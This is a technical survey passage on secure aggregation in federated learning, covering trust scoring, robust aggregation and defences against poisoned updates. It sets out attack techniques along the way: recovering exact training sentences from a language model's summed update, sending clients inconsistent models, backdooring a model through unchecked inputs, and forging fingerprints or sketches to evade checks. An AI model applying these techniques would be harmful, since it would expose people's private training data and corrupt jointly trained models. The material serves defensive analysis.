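*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol for phones, which often drop out and can reach one another only through the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its private value and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels in the total. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 4, clients 1 and 3 share 10, and clients 2 and 3 share 3. If the lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask, the clients send 19, 6 and −4, which add up to 21, the same total as the private values.

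| Client | Private value | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +4, +10 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 | −4, +3 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | −10, −3 | −4 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server adds 19, 6 and −4 to get 21, then divides by three for an average of 7. It never receives the 5, the 7 or the 9.

A real update contains millions or even billions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. The clients convert these numbers to integers, and all arithmetic wraps around at some large number $R$, as hours do on a clock. They can then draw each mask uniformly at random from the integers 0 to $R-1$, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in that range, whatever the original value was.

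The full protocol has five steps.

1. **Key agreement.** Each client picks a secret number $a$ and sends out $g^a$, where $g$ is a public number and the arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back from $g^a$ to $a$. Two clients with secrets $a$ and $b$ can both compute $g^{ab}$. The server relays $g^a$ and $g^b$ but cannot compute $g^{ab}$ from them. The pair uses a scrambled version of $g^{ab}$ as a seed, which a pseudorandom generator expands into a mask as long as the update.
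2. **Secret sharing.** Each client also picks a private seed $b_u$. It splits both its secret key and this seed into shares, encrypts them, and sends one of each to every other client.
3. **Masked upload.** Client $u$ sends the server its value $x_u$ plus all its masks:

$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v>u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{v,u}) \pmod R,$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that clients $u$ and $v$ share and PRG is the generator.

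4. **Consistency check.** The server sends round a list of the clients whose uploads arrived, and the clients sign it.
5. **Unmasking.** The clients send the server the shares it needs to remove the remaining masks from the total.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 exist mostly because clients drop out. If client 3 disappears before uploading, the server gets 19 + 6 = 25. The two remaining clients' values add up to 12, and the other 13 comes from the masks 10 and 3, which client 3's upload would have cancelled. The other clients therefore send the server their shares of client 3's key. The server uses these shares to rebuild the key, then recomputes the two masks and subtracts them.

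The splitting method is Shamir's secret sharing, in which any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild a secret, while $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about it. For $t = 2$, a client draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of its secret, and gives every other client a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

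Rebuilding a client's key can expose its data if the client was only slow. If client 3's upload of −4 arrives after the server has recovered the masks 10 and 3, the server can add 13 and read the private value, 9. The private mask $\mathrm{PRG}(b_u)$ prevents this. For each client, the others give the server shares of the key if that client dropped out, or shares of the private seed if it uploaded in time, but never both. The server therefore cannot remove the private mask from a late upload.

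### The threshold and the guarantee

A malicious server could try to collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that client 3 dropped out and others that it did not. The signatures in step 4 prevent this if the threshold $t$ is high enough. A client releases its shares only after seeing at least $t$ signatures on the list it received, so two different lists need $2t$ signatures. Of the $n$ clients, the $n_C$ who collude with the server will sign both lists and the rest will sign only one, which yields at most $n + n_C$ signatures. The trick fails if

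$$2t > n + n_C.$$

With 100 clients and no colluders, $t = 51$ is enough. With 33 colluders, the threshold has to be 67, and the sum then contains the updates of at least 34 honest clients. A higher threshold allows fewer clients to drop out, so at $t = 67$ the round fails if more than 33 do. The calculation also assumes a limit on the number of colluders, which a server could exceed by choosing colluding clients for the round.

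If these conditions hold, the server and its colluders learn nothing about the other clients' values except their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues prove this by showing that a program given only the colluders' values and the sum of the rest could produce messages that nobody could feasibly tell from the real ones. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Against a malicious server, it also requires a trusted registry of the clients' public keys. Without one, the server could invent 99 clients, place one real client among them, and know every mask that client uses. Registering keys is easier for hospitals than for phones, and trust scores also need stable identities, so both measures suit cross-silo training better than cross-device training.

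### What the sum itself reveals

The guarantee covers individual updates but not what an attacker can work out from their sum. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered whole sentences from the sum alone. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It compares the model before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution.

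The attacker then collects the tokens in the remaining update and assembles them into candidate sentences. For each candidate, it computes the update that training on that sentence would have caused and checks whether that update is in the sum. It subtracts the updates for the sentences that pass and searches again, because removing them exposes fainter traces of the rest. In one test, four other clients had each trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on 32 short film-review sentences. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, all of them exact.

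Masks do not hinder this attack, because it never uses an individual upload, but larger rounds make it less effective. With 512 sentences in the sum, the attack recovered just over 40% of them, and the share approached zero as the sums grew further. The full attack also requires a model with a particular internal layout. A reduced version tried on GPT-2, which has a different layout, recovered at most 10 sentences in any test, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. A few hospitals that fine-tune a language model on short notes are therefore more exposed than thousands of phones. The sum does not record who wrote a recovered sentence, but the sentence itself may identify the writer.

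Adding random noise to the shared update stopped the attack at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried, but limiting the size of updates had no effect. Noise may not remain effective, because Kalikman and colleagues' single-update attack succeeded at noise levels that had defeated its predecessor.

### A server that sends different models

A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking it. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, observed that each client computes its update from the model the server sends, so the server partly controls what goes into the sum. To learn client 2's value, for example, the server sends client 2 the real model and sends clients 1 and 3 an altered one on which training changes nothing. Clients 1 and 3 then mask and upload updates of zero. The masks cancel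 as usual, and the sum is client 2's value, 7.

The attack works with any number of clients and against a perfect secure aggregation protocol. The server still learns only the sum, so the attack does not contradict the proof. The proof takes the clients' inputs as given, but in federated learning the clients compute them from the model the server sends.

A client can easily notice that its update is zero everywhere, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it should then leave the round. If every client but the target left, too few would remain to unmask the sum. But they describe a subtler attack, in which the server suppresses as few as two parameters in the other clients' updates and uses the same two in the target's update as a signal. In their tests, the signal showed whether a chosen image was in the target's batch, with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images. A client could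 not reliably detect this attack, because updates normally contain many zeros.

A stronger remedy is for clients to check that they all received the same model. They have to sign the messages they send one another, since the server relays these and could otherwise alter them. This prevents the server from sending different models to different clients, but not from sending the same harmful model to everyone.

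More recent protocols reduce the dependence on a single server. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, divide the clients among several aggregators, any of which may misbehave, and reshuffle the groups in every round. Each client adds a little noise that remains in the sum. This should give some protection against model inconsistency, because clients whose updates are zero still add noise, but how much is hidden depends on the amount of noise. Comparing models would be harder in this design because the aggregators do not agree on a single model in each round, so clients in different groups may legitimately have different models.

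### Inputs that nobody checks

Now suppose that client 3 dishonestly enters 900 instead of 9. The sum becomes 912, and the average jumps from 7 to 304. With the small masks used above, client 3 would upload 887, which stands out against the other clients' 19 and 6. With masks drawn from a large range, its upload would not reveal the false value. In the next table, numbers wrap around at 10,000 and the masks are 4,821 (clients 1 and 2), 2,310 (clients 1 and 3) and 6,154 (clients 2 and 3).

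| Client 3 enters | Upload 1 | Upload 2 | Upload 3 | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7,136 | 1,340 | 1,545 | 21 |
| 900 | 7,136 | 1,340 | 2,436 | 912 |

A server that sees 912 may suspect that a client has cheated, but it cannot tell which one from the uploads, so it cannot remove that client's update or lower its trust score. If the same clients return in different combinations, the server may eventually notice that one of them is always present when the sum is wrong, but only if the sum is visibly wrong.

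Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their protocol does not check that inputs are within any bounds, so a client could, for instance, double its real values and would be hard to detect. In the example, client 3 would enter 18 and the average would rise from 7 to 10, a value that honest clients might well have produced. If the result is obviously malformed, they propose running the protocol again with other clients. Clients could also prove cryptographically that their updates are within bounds, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

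The limitation remains despite many improvements to the protocol. According to Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, secure aggregation schemes that tolerate dropouts still do not prevent poisoned updates from corrupting the result. This can be easy to miss because papers on secure aggregation also describe security against "Byzantine" or "malicious" parties. Del Pozzo and colleagues classify attackers by their aim: obtaining other clients' private data, corrupting the computation, degrading the model, or any of these together with halting the system. In their classification, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues deals with clients who attack privacy. A client who enters 900 is attacking the model and can do so while following every step of the protocol correctly. Del Pozzo and colleagues' own protocol tolerates aggregators that behave arbitrarily, but it assumes that clients follow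 the rules.

### Why one wrongly trusted client is enough

If the protocol does not limit what a client can enter, the combination rule would have to limit the effect. A weighted sum cannot do this, whatever the weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in a few lines. Suppose the server combines $m$ updates with fixed weights $\lambda_k$, none of them zero:

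$$A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k\,\Delta_k.$$

Let client $m$ be the attacker and let $v$ be any result it wants. It sends

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(v - \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\lambda_k\,\Delta_k\Big).$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_m$ and adding the other terms gives $A = v$ exactly. The earlier calculation for plain averaging is the special case where each client's weight is its share of the training examples.

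The same proof covers trust scores that the server settles before the round. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and a reputation $r_k$ from earlier rounds, its weight is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}.$$

Nothing a client sends in the current round changes its weight, so the rule is still a fixed weighted sum. Setting an attacker's weight to zero stops it, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to know which client is the attacker. A low but nonzero weight only means the attacker has to send a larger number. If clients 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.45 and client 3 has 0.10, client 3 can still make the weighted average 304 by sending 2,986. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* weights updates in this way, and *VARS-FL* chooses clients by reputation and then averages their updates, so one admitted attacker can dictate the combined update in either system. The separate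 vote in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* may still reject the resulting model.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the other clients' updates. Secure aggregation hides these from clients too, but this makes little difference, because the attacker can guess them and miss its target only by the weighted error of the guess. For example, if client 3 wants an average of 304 and wrongly assumes that the others hold zero, it enters 912 and gets 308. The wrap-around at $R$ doesn't prevent this either, because a client can enter numbers outside the range meant for honest inputs and so reach any total that the arithmetic can represent.

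Secure aggregation also reduces the server's control over the weights. The server cannot multiply the uploads by trust scores after they arrive, because the masks would no longer cancel. With the small masks and weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, it would compute 19 + 6 − 2 = 23 instead of the correct weighted sum, 5 + 7 + 4.5 = 16.5. In this protocol each client has to multiply its own update by its weight before masking it, and a malicious client can ignore that instruction. The server could group clients with similar scores, run the protocol within each group and weight the group sums, but this would hide each client among fewer others. Within a group, the server can enforce only its decision to admit or exclude a client.

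For any system that combines updates with weights fixed in advance and has no further check, these results refute the third premise, that attackers who get through can do only limited damage. Trust-based selection makes an attacker less likely to take part, but does not reduce what it can do once selected. In the earlier example of a screened pool, about one round in ten still included an attacker, which could then set the model's parameters to any values.

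A server that keeps old versions of the model and tests each new one can undo crude sabotage, losing only one round of training. Testing accuracy offers less protection against an attacker who picks $v$ so that the new model performs normally on ordinary inputs. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit such parameters unseen, which makes it easier to replace the model with a backdoored one.

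### Weights that depend on the current updates

The proof works because the attacker can treat $\lambda_m$ as a constant when it solves for $\Delta_m$. If the server computes the weights from the updates it has just received, $\lambda_m$ changes with $\Delta_m$, and the equation may have no solution. Suppose the server averages only the values within 10 of the median. If client 3 enters 900, the median of 5, 7 and 900 is 7, so the server discards the 900 and averages the other two to get 6. Client 3 has the most influence at the edge of the limit, where it can raise the average to at most about 9.7 by entering 17, or lower it to no lower than about 2.3 by entering −5.

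FLTrust weights and rescales each current update, so the proof does not cover it either. In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server builds a reference model from a small clean dataset extended with synthetic examples. It scores each current update by how far the update departs from this model and how equally it treats different groups of people, then drops updates that score below a threshold.

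A rule that the proof does not cover is not necessarily robust. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The proof does not cover this rule because the choice depends on the current updates. The rule withstands a single attacker, but two attackers can defeat it together. Suppose honest clients hold 5, 7 and 9, and one attacker sends 1,000. The second attacker sends 255.25, which is the average of all five values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks 255.25. Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues propose instead, measures each update's distance only to its nearest neighbours, so remote updates no longer count.

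All of these rules need information about individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A server that applied the median rule to the masked uploads would be comparing random numbers. In the example with 900, the uploads are 7,136, 1,340 and 2,436, and the median, 2,436, is the attacker's upload.

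## Scoring clients whose updates are hidden

Like the median rule, most trust scores need individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their total. The fourth premise therefore depends on scoring clients another way. Clients can report something other than their updates, the server can score sums over small groups, the parties can compute scores on encrypted data, or clients can prove facts about what they upload. Each approach reveals more to the server than a single total would, relies on an extra party, or adds a lot of computation.

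### Scoring a model's responses

Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, compare what clients' models do instead of comparing their parameters. For a task with $C$ classes, each client takes three steps after training:

1. It draws ten random inputs for each class. All clients start from the same ones.
2. It adjusts each input by gradient descent to make its own model's raw score for that class as high as possible.
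3. It records the model's raw scores for all $C$ classes on each adjusted input, and averages them over the ten inputs of each class.

The result is a $C \times C$ table, which the paper calls a fingerprint. With ten classes, it holds 100 numbers and takes up 400 bytes, regardless of the model's size. The server then runs Krum, or a rule derived from it, on the distances between fingerprints.

Tijani and colleagues measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacker ranks as more distant than a randomly chosen honest client. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Under a backdoor attack with a nine-pixel trigger, ranking by fingerprints gave AUCs between 0.988 and 1.000, always within 0.006 of those from the full parameters. The team also trained models under four attacks (two backdoors and two kinds of label flipping), with two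 attackers among the ten or twelve clients in each round. In 11 of the 12 settings, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time under plain averaging, but at most 17.41% of the time with fingerprints.

All of these tests used IID data, which makes honest clients easy to recognise. Tijani and colleagues prove that selection admits only honest clients if the attackers' fingerprints are far enough from the honest ones. With ten clients, two attackers and one place to fill, this guarantee requires each attacker's fingerprint to be over 10% farther from every honest fingerprint than any two honest fingerprints are from each other. Uneven data increase the distances between honest fingerprints, so attackers stand out less.

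A more basic problem is that clients can forge their fingerprints. Each client computes its own fingerprint, and nothing verifies that it matches the update. An attacker could train one model honestly, report that model's fingerprint, and upload a poisoned update. Tijani and colleagues did not test this attack. An attack is possible even with a truthful fingerprint, because their largest model has 4.9 million parameters and the fingerprint has only 100 numbers. An attacker can therefore change the parameters in millions of independent directions that, to a first approximation, leave the fingerprint unchanged.

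The method also does not hide the updates by itself, since clients still upload them for aggregation. The Krum version takes one client's parameters as the new model, so it cannot hide them. The Multi-Krum version averages three of the ten clients, and secure aggregation could hide each of the three among the others. Computing the fingerprint took each client 78% to 217% as long as a round of training. In earlier experiments on the two smaller models, a tenth as many adjustment steps worked about as well.

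### Testing groups of clients

Laboratories sometimes pool blood samples and test the pool, because one negative result clears everyone in it. A server can test clients the same way by running secure aggregation within small, overlapping groups and testing each group's sum. For example, nine clients could form a three-by-three grid in which each row and each column is a group.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
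|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | client 1 | client 2 | client 3 |
| Row 2 | client 4 | client 5 | client 6 |
| Row 3 | client 7 | client 8 | client 9 |

If client 5 is the only attacker and the tests make no errors, row 2 and column B fail and the other four groups pass. Every client except client 5 belongs to a group that passed, so the server can identify client 5 as the attacker. If clients 1 and 5 both attack, rows 1 and 2 and columns A and B fail, and the server cannot tell the attackers from clients 2 and 4. Three attackers on the diagonal make all six groups fail.

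*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with 15 clients in eight groups of four. The grouping comes from an error-correcting code, a scheme for locating errors in a message. The server tests each group's average model on 100 validation examples, sorts the groups into clusters, and treats the best cluster as clean. These tests can be wrong, so a decoder then uses all eight results to calculate the probability that each client is malicious.

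Larger groups hide clients better but are less likely to be free of attackers. With five attackers among 15 clients, a random group contains no attacker 43% of the time if it has two clients, 15% if it has four, and 0.7% if it has eight. One attacker's effect on the average also shrinks as the group grows, which makes the test less sensitive.

| Clients | Groups | Clients per group | Each update hidden among | Attackers the grouping supports |
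|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 1 | no others | server can test each client |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 4 clients | 5 |
| 30 | 12 | 6 | 6 clients | 8 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 clients | server cannot identify any |

In the two middle rows, the last column gives the largest number of attackers that can be placed at random while keeping the chance that every group contains at least one attacker to 20% or less.

Group size alone does not settle how much the server learns, because it can add and subtract the group sums. If $u_1,\dots,u_g$ are the sums, the server can form any combination

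$$b_1u_1 + b_2u_2 + \dots + b_gu_g.$$

Xhemrishi and colleagues define the level of privacy as the smallest number of clients left in any such combination that does not cancel completely. In the grid, row 1 minus column A leaves clients 2, 3, 4 and 7. The smallest number for the grid is three, so it gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among three clients.

This guarantee covers the group sums but not the later sum over the clients that remain. Suppose the server excludes client 5 and then runs secure aggregation over the other eight clients' updates from the same round. The three row sums add up to the total for all nine clients, so subtracting the new sum from that total reveals client 5's update. If the test wrongly flagged client 5, the server has exposed an honest client's update. The server can avoid this by waiting until the next round to aggregate updates from the remaining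 clients.

The experiments with 15 clients tested the groups only once, in the first or fifth round. On CIFAR-10, five attackers labelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the model classified nearly 40% of horses as deer. Group testing reduced this to 18.32% with a cautious decoding rule and 5.32% with one that flags clients more readily. The testing round required about twice as much communication as an ordinary round of secure aggregation.

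Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that attackers corrupt their data before training and do not adapt afterwards, so the test would miss an attacker who behaves well until it is over. To detect the horse attack, the server also tracked how many examples of the attacked class each group's model recognised. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring every class this way, but that would not reveal a backdoor that leaves ordinary examples alone. The decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the method suits fewer than about 50 clients.

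### Group scores over many rounds

Testing in every round gives a patient attacker fewer chances. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) changes the groups from round to round and scores clients by comparing how much each group's model improves. When one group's model improves more than another's, members of the better group gain a point and members of the other lose one. Members of a group that does not improve the model also lose a point. Over 20 rounds, an attacker keeps appearing in groups that do badly.

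The table gives F1 scores for 15 clients, where 1 means the server flagged every attacker and no other client. The attackers shifted all their labels by one class.

| Data | Attackers | Group comparisons over all rounds | Best single round of FedGT | Cosine scores on visible updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 1 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
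| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, non-IID | 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

On the non-IID photographs, group comparisons detected attackers better than cosine scores computed from every individual update. Hiding updates therefore need not make detection worse, although the cosine method, which compares each client with the combined model, makes weak use of visible updates. The results also varied a great deal. With one attacker on these photographs, the result of 0.72 had a standard deviation of 0.36.

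Repeated testing weakens privacy, as Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine group sums from several rounds. Eight sums in each of two rounds give 16 equations for 15 unknown models. If the models were identical in both rounds and enough of the equations were independent, the server could solve for every model. Choosing groups that prevent this is an open problem.

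### Groups with two servers

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two servers. Each client adds random noise to its model for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other, so the average of the two copies is the model itself. Ten clients are arranged into one group of all ten and six groups of three. One server measures how far each group's average is from the overall average, then gives each client a total by adding up the distances for its groups. The servers keep the eight clients whose totals are closest to the median. Those clients earn credit and the others lose it. A client that runs out of credit has to leave.

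DSFL repairs an earlier design, LSFL. In LSFL, one server sent the other a value for each client equal to half the client's noisy copy minus the overall average. Subtracting one client's value from another's cancels the average, so if a single client revealed its own copy, the receiving server could work out everyone else's.

The example grouping in Herath and colleagues' paper has a similar weakness. One group contains clients 1, 6 and 8, and another contains clients 1, 6 and 9. The server that measures the distances has both groups' sums, so it can subtract them to get the difference between client 8's model and client 9's. If client 9 colludes with that server, the server can recover client 8's model. Groups chosen by FedGT's measure of privacy would avoid this. The scoring is also uneven. Client 1 belongs to three of the small groups and client 3 to only one, so client 1 accumulates more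 distance even if both are honest.

With 20% of clients flipping labels and reversing their updates, DSFL reached 97.15% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 data, and LSFL reached 97.53%. The comparison with plain averaging is hard to trust because the results for plain averaging are inconsistent. On non-IID data from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it scores 9.39% with one tenth of clients malicious in one table, but 28.10% with one fifth malicious in another. The time and data figures are more useful. A round with ten clients took 55.9 milliseconds and used 1,088 kilobytes, about twice as much as plain averaging, while a scheme based on encryption took 1,020.3 milliseconds and used 13.2 megabytes. The saving over encryption depends on the two servers never sharing what they hold, since together they hold every model.

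### Clients that prove their own scores

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted result. Partially homomorphic schemes support only one operation, usually addition. Fully homomorphic schemes are far slower but also support multiplication, which is needed to compute scores such as FLTrust's.

*ByzSFL* avoids the slower kind by moving the scoring to the clients. It uses two servers, one that adds and one that decrypts, and a round goes as follows:

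1. The decrypting server computes a reference update on its root dataset and sends it to every client.
2. Each client computes its own FLTrust score, rescales its update and multiplies it by the score. It then encrypts the result and the score.
3. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did this correctly without revealing the update or the score.
4. The adding server checks the proofs, drops clients whose proofs fail, and adds up the encrypted updates and scores.
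5. The decrypting server decrypts the two totals and divides one by the other.

Unlike ordinary masking, this scheme detects a client that does not apply its weight. One server adds the encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them, and a second server decrypts only the totals. If the two servers colluded, they could decrypt every update.

For a model of 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds under fully homomorphic encryption. Encryption and decryption take up most of the time, which grows in proportion to the model's size. With 304,000 parameters and only two clients, a round took 166 seconds and each client sent 128 megabytes. At that rate, a round with the 4.9-million-parameter model from the LiBRA tests would take about 45 minutes, and each client would send about 2 gigabytes. The proof is only 803 bytes long.

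*ByzSFL* reports time and traffic but no experiments with attackers. Its proof shows that the weight is correct for the update, not that the client trained honestly. The design may also make FLTrust easier to attack. In the original FLTrust, an attacker has to guess the server's reference update. In *ByzSFL*, the server sends it to every client, so an attacker can calculate its own score in advance and choose the angle at which its update does the most harm. The design therefore resolves the conflict behind the fourth premise but makes the second premise harder to satisfy.

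### Servers that compute on encrypted updates

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring on the servers. Two or more servers each hold part of a decryption key, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything, so one honest server can stop the others from doing so. Before scoring, each client's encrypted update is multiplied by a secret random number $r$, which is the same for all clients in the round. The servers compute the quantities that an aggregation rule needs, decrypt the scaled results, and use the decrypted values for sorting and selection. Scaling by $r$ leaves the order of distances unchanged if $r$ is positive. Kasyap and colleagues implemented Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust in this way.

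The common multiplier conceals the scale of the updates but not their direction. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt each entry of a client's update multiplied by the matching entry of the reference update and by $r$. Suppose a client's update is (0, 3, −1), the reference is (2, 1, 5) and $r$ is 50. The servers decrypt (0, 150, −250). They also have the reference, so they can divide by it to get (0, 150, −50), which is the client's update multiplied by 50. This also shows which entries are zero, and in a language model that reveals which words the client used. The protocol adds a little noise to protect $r$ from colluding clients, but keeps it too small to change the order of the values, so it hides little else.

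Another doubt is whether the protocol's commitments keep the updates hidden. A commitment is a public value that fixes a secret number so that others can check later calculations. Here each client publishes $g^u$ for every entry $u$ of its update, where $g$ is public. Recovering $u$ from $g^u$ is infeasible when $u$ has an astronomical number of possible values. But if the client encodes each entry in 16 bits, only 65,536 values are possible, and anyone can try them all. Adding a random component to each commitment would prevent this.

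The amount of communication depends heavily on the aggregation rule. With 100 clients, two servers and 100,000 parameters, FLTrust needed 0.26 gigabytes, the trimmed mean 2.3 and Krum 13. Kasyap and colleagues also report that accuracy fell little when up to 40% of clients were malicious, under one untargeted attack and one backdoor. They give no attack success rate, so the backdoor result shows only that the model stayed accurate on ordinary inputs.

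*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* also combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, and its commitments do contain a random component. The server scores each update by its cosine with the average, excludes those below a threshold, and proves to outsiders that it followed the rules. The proofs hide which clients it rejected and how many, so attackers cannot use rejections to learn the threshold. The scheme stops the server from secretly inventing trust scores, but it does not reconcile scoring with secure aggregation, because the server receives every update in readable form. Average accuracy loss under attack was below 4%, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes.

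### Proving only that an update is small

A client can prove with less work that its update is no longer than some limit $B$, and the server then needs no score. Kasyap and colleagues discuss three earlier systems, RoFL, ELSA and ACORN, that add checks of this kind to secure aggregation. RoFL and ACORN use one server, and ELSA uses two.

Suppose $m$ clients take part and $k$ of them, the set $M$, are attackers. Their contribution to the plain average satisfies

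$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert \;\le\; \frac{kB}{m}.$$

The attackers can shift the average by at most $kB/m$ compared with a round in which they send only zeros. The shift can be twice as large compared with a round in which they train honestly, because an honest update may point the opposite way. In the earlier example with private values of 5, 7 and 9, a limit of 10 means that client 3 can raise the average to at most 7.3, rather than to 304.

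The limit also makes trust weights useful again. If client $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the attackers' contribution is at most $B$ times their combined weight. A server could enforce the weights under masking by requiring client $i$ to prove that its weighted update is no longer than $\lambda_i B$. A client that skipped the multiplication would still be held to that limit. Trust-based selection and secure aggregation do not bound the damage on their own, but they do when combined with the limit.

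A small shift can still do harm. With 100 clients, five of them attackers, and honest updates of length 1, an operator might set $B$ at 10 to avoid rejecting honest clients with unusual data. The attackers can then shift the average by 0.5. The honest updates would move the model by 0.95 if they all pointed the same way, but by only about 0.1 if they were at right angles to one another, in which case the five attackers would outweigh the other 95 clients. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round. If a backdoor lies in a direction that honest updates hardly affect, those updates will do little to undo it.

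Tightening $B$ excludes more honest clients, and a fixed $B$ becomes looser as training converges and honest updates shrink. Kasyap and colleagues make a related criticism of ELSA, ACORN and a similar system, whose limits refer to the previous global model and don't account for how updates are distributed in the current round. Some systems limit each entry of the update instead of its length. If no entry may exceed $b$, an update with $d$ entries can still have length $b\sqrt{d}$, which is 1,000 times $b$ for a model with a million parameters.

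Proving the size of an update can also be slow. In the comparison by Kasyap and colleagues, with 818,000 parameters, RoFL took 4,742 seconds, ELSA 18.1 and PRoVeFL about 1. *ByzSFL*'s proof of an FLTrust score is more complex than RoFL's check, but it took 38 seconds against RoFL's 122 to 131. The proof system and the number of servers therefore affect the running time more than the complexity of the statement that clients prove.

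### Protected hardware

Some processors have an isolated area, called an enclave, whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Clients can encrypt their updates for the enclave, and the program inside decrypts them, scores them and releases only the new model. Any scoring rule can run there on the decrypted updates, including rules that are impractical under encryption. Herath and colleagues mention one such system, SEAR, and note that it depends on particular hardware and may not scale well.

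With an enclave, clients have to trust the chip's maker and the program inside instead of the server's operator. A flaw in the chip or the program could expose every update at once, whereas with groups of four, a curious server sees only sums. Running FLTrust in an enclave also doesn't improve its scores, so an attacker who can fool it on an ordinary server can fool it there too.

### Scoring a compressed sketch

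The server could also score a short summary of each update, called a sketch, and leave the full update masked. One way to make a sketch is to multiply the update by a random matrix $P$ with few rows:

$$s_i = P\,\Delta_i.$$

Each client sends its sketch to the server. The server scores the sketches and returns a weight to each client, which multiplies its update by that weight before masking it. This stays close to the original pairing of trust scores and secure aggregation, because the server assesses the current update but still receives only a weighted total of the updates.

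A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss shows that the length a sketch needs to preserve distances depends on the number of clients and the accuracy required, but not on the size of the model. About 1,100 numbers are enough to keep all squared distances among 100 clients within 20% of their true values. Tijani and colleagues compared their fingerprints with random summaries of only ten numbers, and the summaries' AUC was between 0.017 and 0.285 lower. Ten numbers are far fewer than the theorem calls for, so this result is weak evidence about longer sketches.

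A client can forge a sketch as easily as a fingerprint, but sketches allow a check. Because multiplication by $P$ respects addition, honest clients' sketches must satisfy

$$P\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\Delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i.$$

The server can compute both sides from the unmasked total and the sketches it holds. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, someone has cheated, but the server cannot tell who.

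An attacker who knows $P$ in advance can pass this check by training honestly and then adding a vector $v$ for which $Pv = 0$, which leaves the sketch unchanged. $P$ has only 1,100 rows and the model has 4.9 million parameters, so the space of such vectors has almost as many dimensions as the model has parameters. The server can prevent this by revealing $P$ only after clients have committed to their updates, but then each client must also prove that its masked upload matches its commitment.

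Sketches leak information too. A server can test a guess about a client's data by computing the update those data would cause, sketching it, and comparing the result with the client's sketch. This is easiest when the client trained on only a few examples.

### Whether the pairing still does without a dedicated defence

For a few hospitals or companies, group testing comes close to satisfying the fourth premise if hiding each update in a group of four is enough and attackers only corrupt their labels. The evidence for phones is much thinner. FedGT's decoder is impractical for thousands of clients, the *ByzSFL* measurements go up to only 304,000 parameters, and the LiBRA tests did not cover uneven data or forged fingerprints.

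Each of these systems needs an additional defence to reconcile trust scores with masking. *ByzSFL* and PRoVeFL run robust aggregation rules (FLTrust, Krum or the trimmed mean) in encrypted form. A proof of size limits what a minority can do, as those rules also do. FedGT comes closer to an attack-specific defence when its server monitors the class under attack. Once the server can read only totals, the added rule or limit provides most of the model's protection, which the original claim attributed to trust scores and secure aggregation alone. A designer can still claim, however, to have no separate component for backdoors or collusion.

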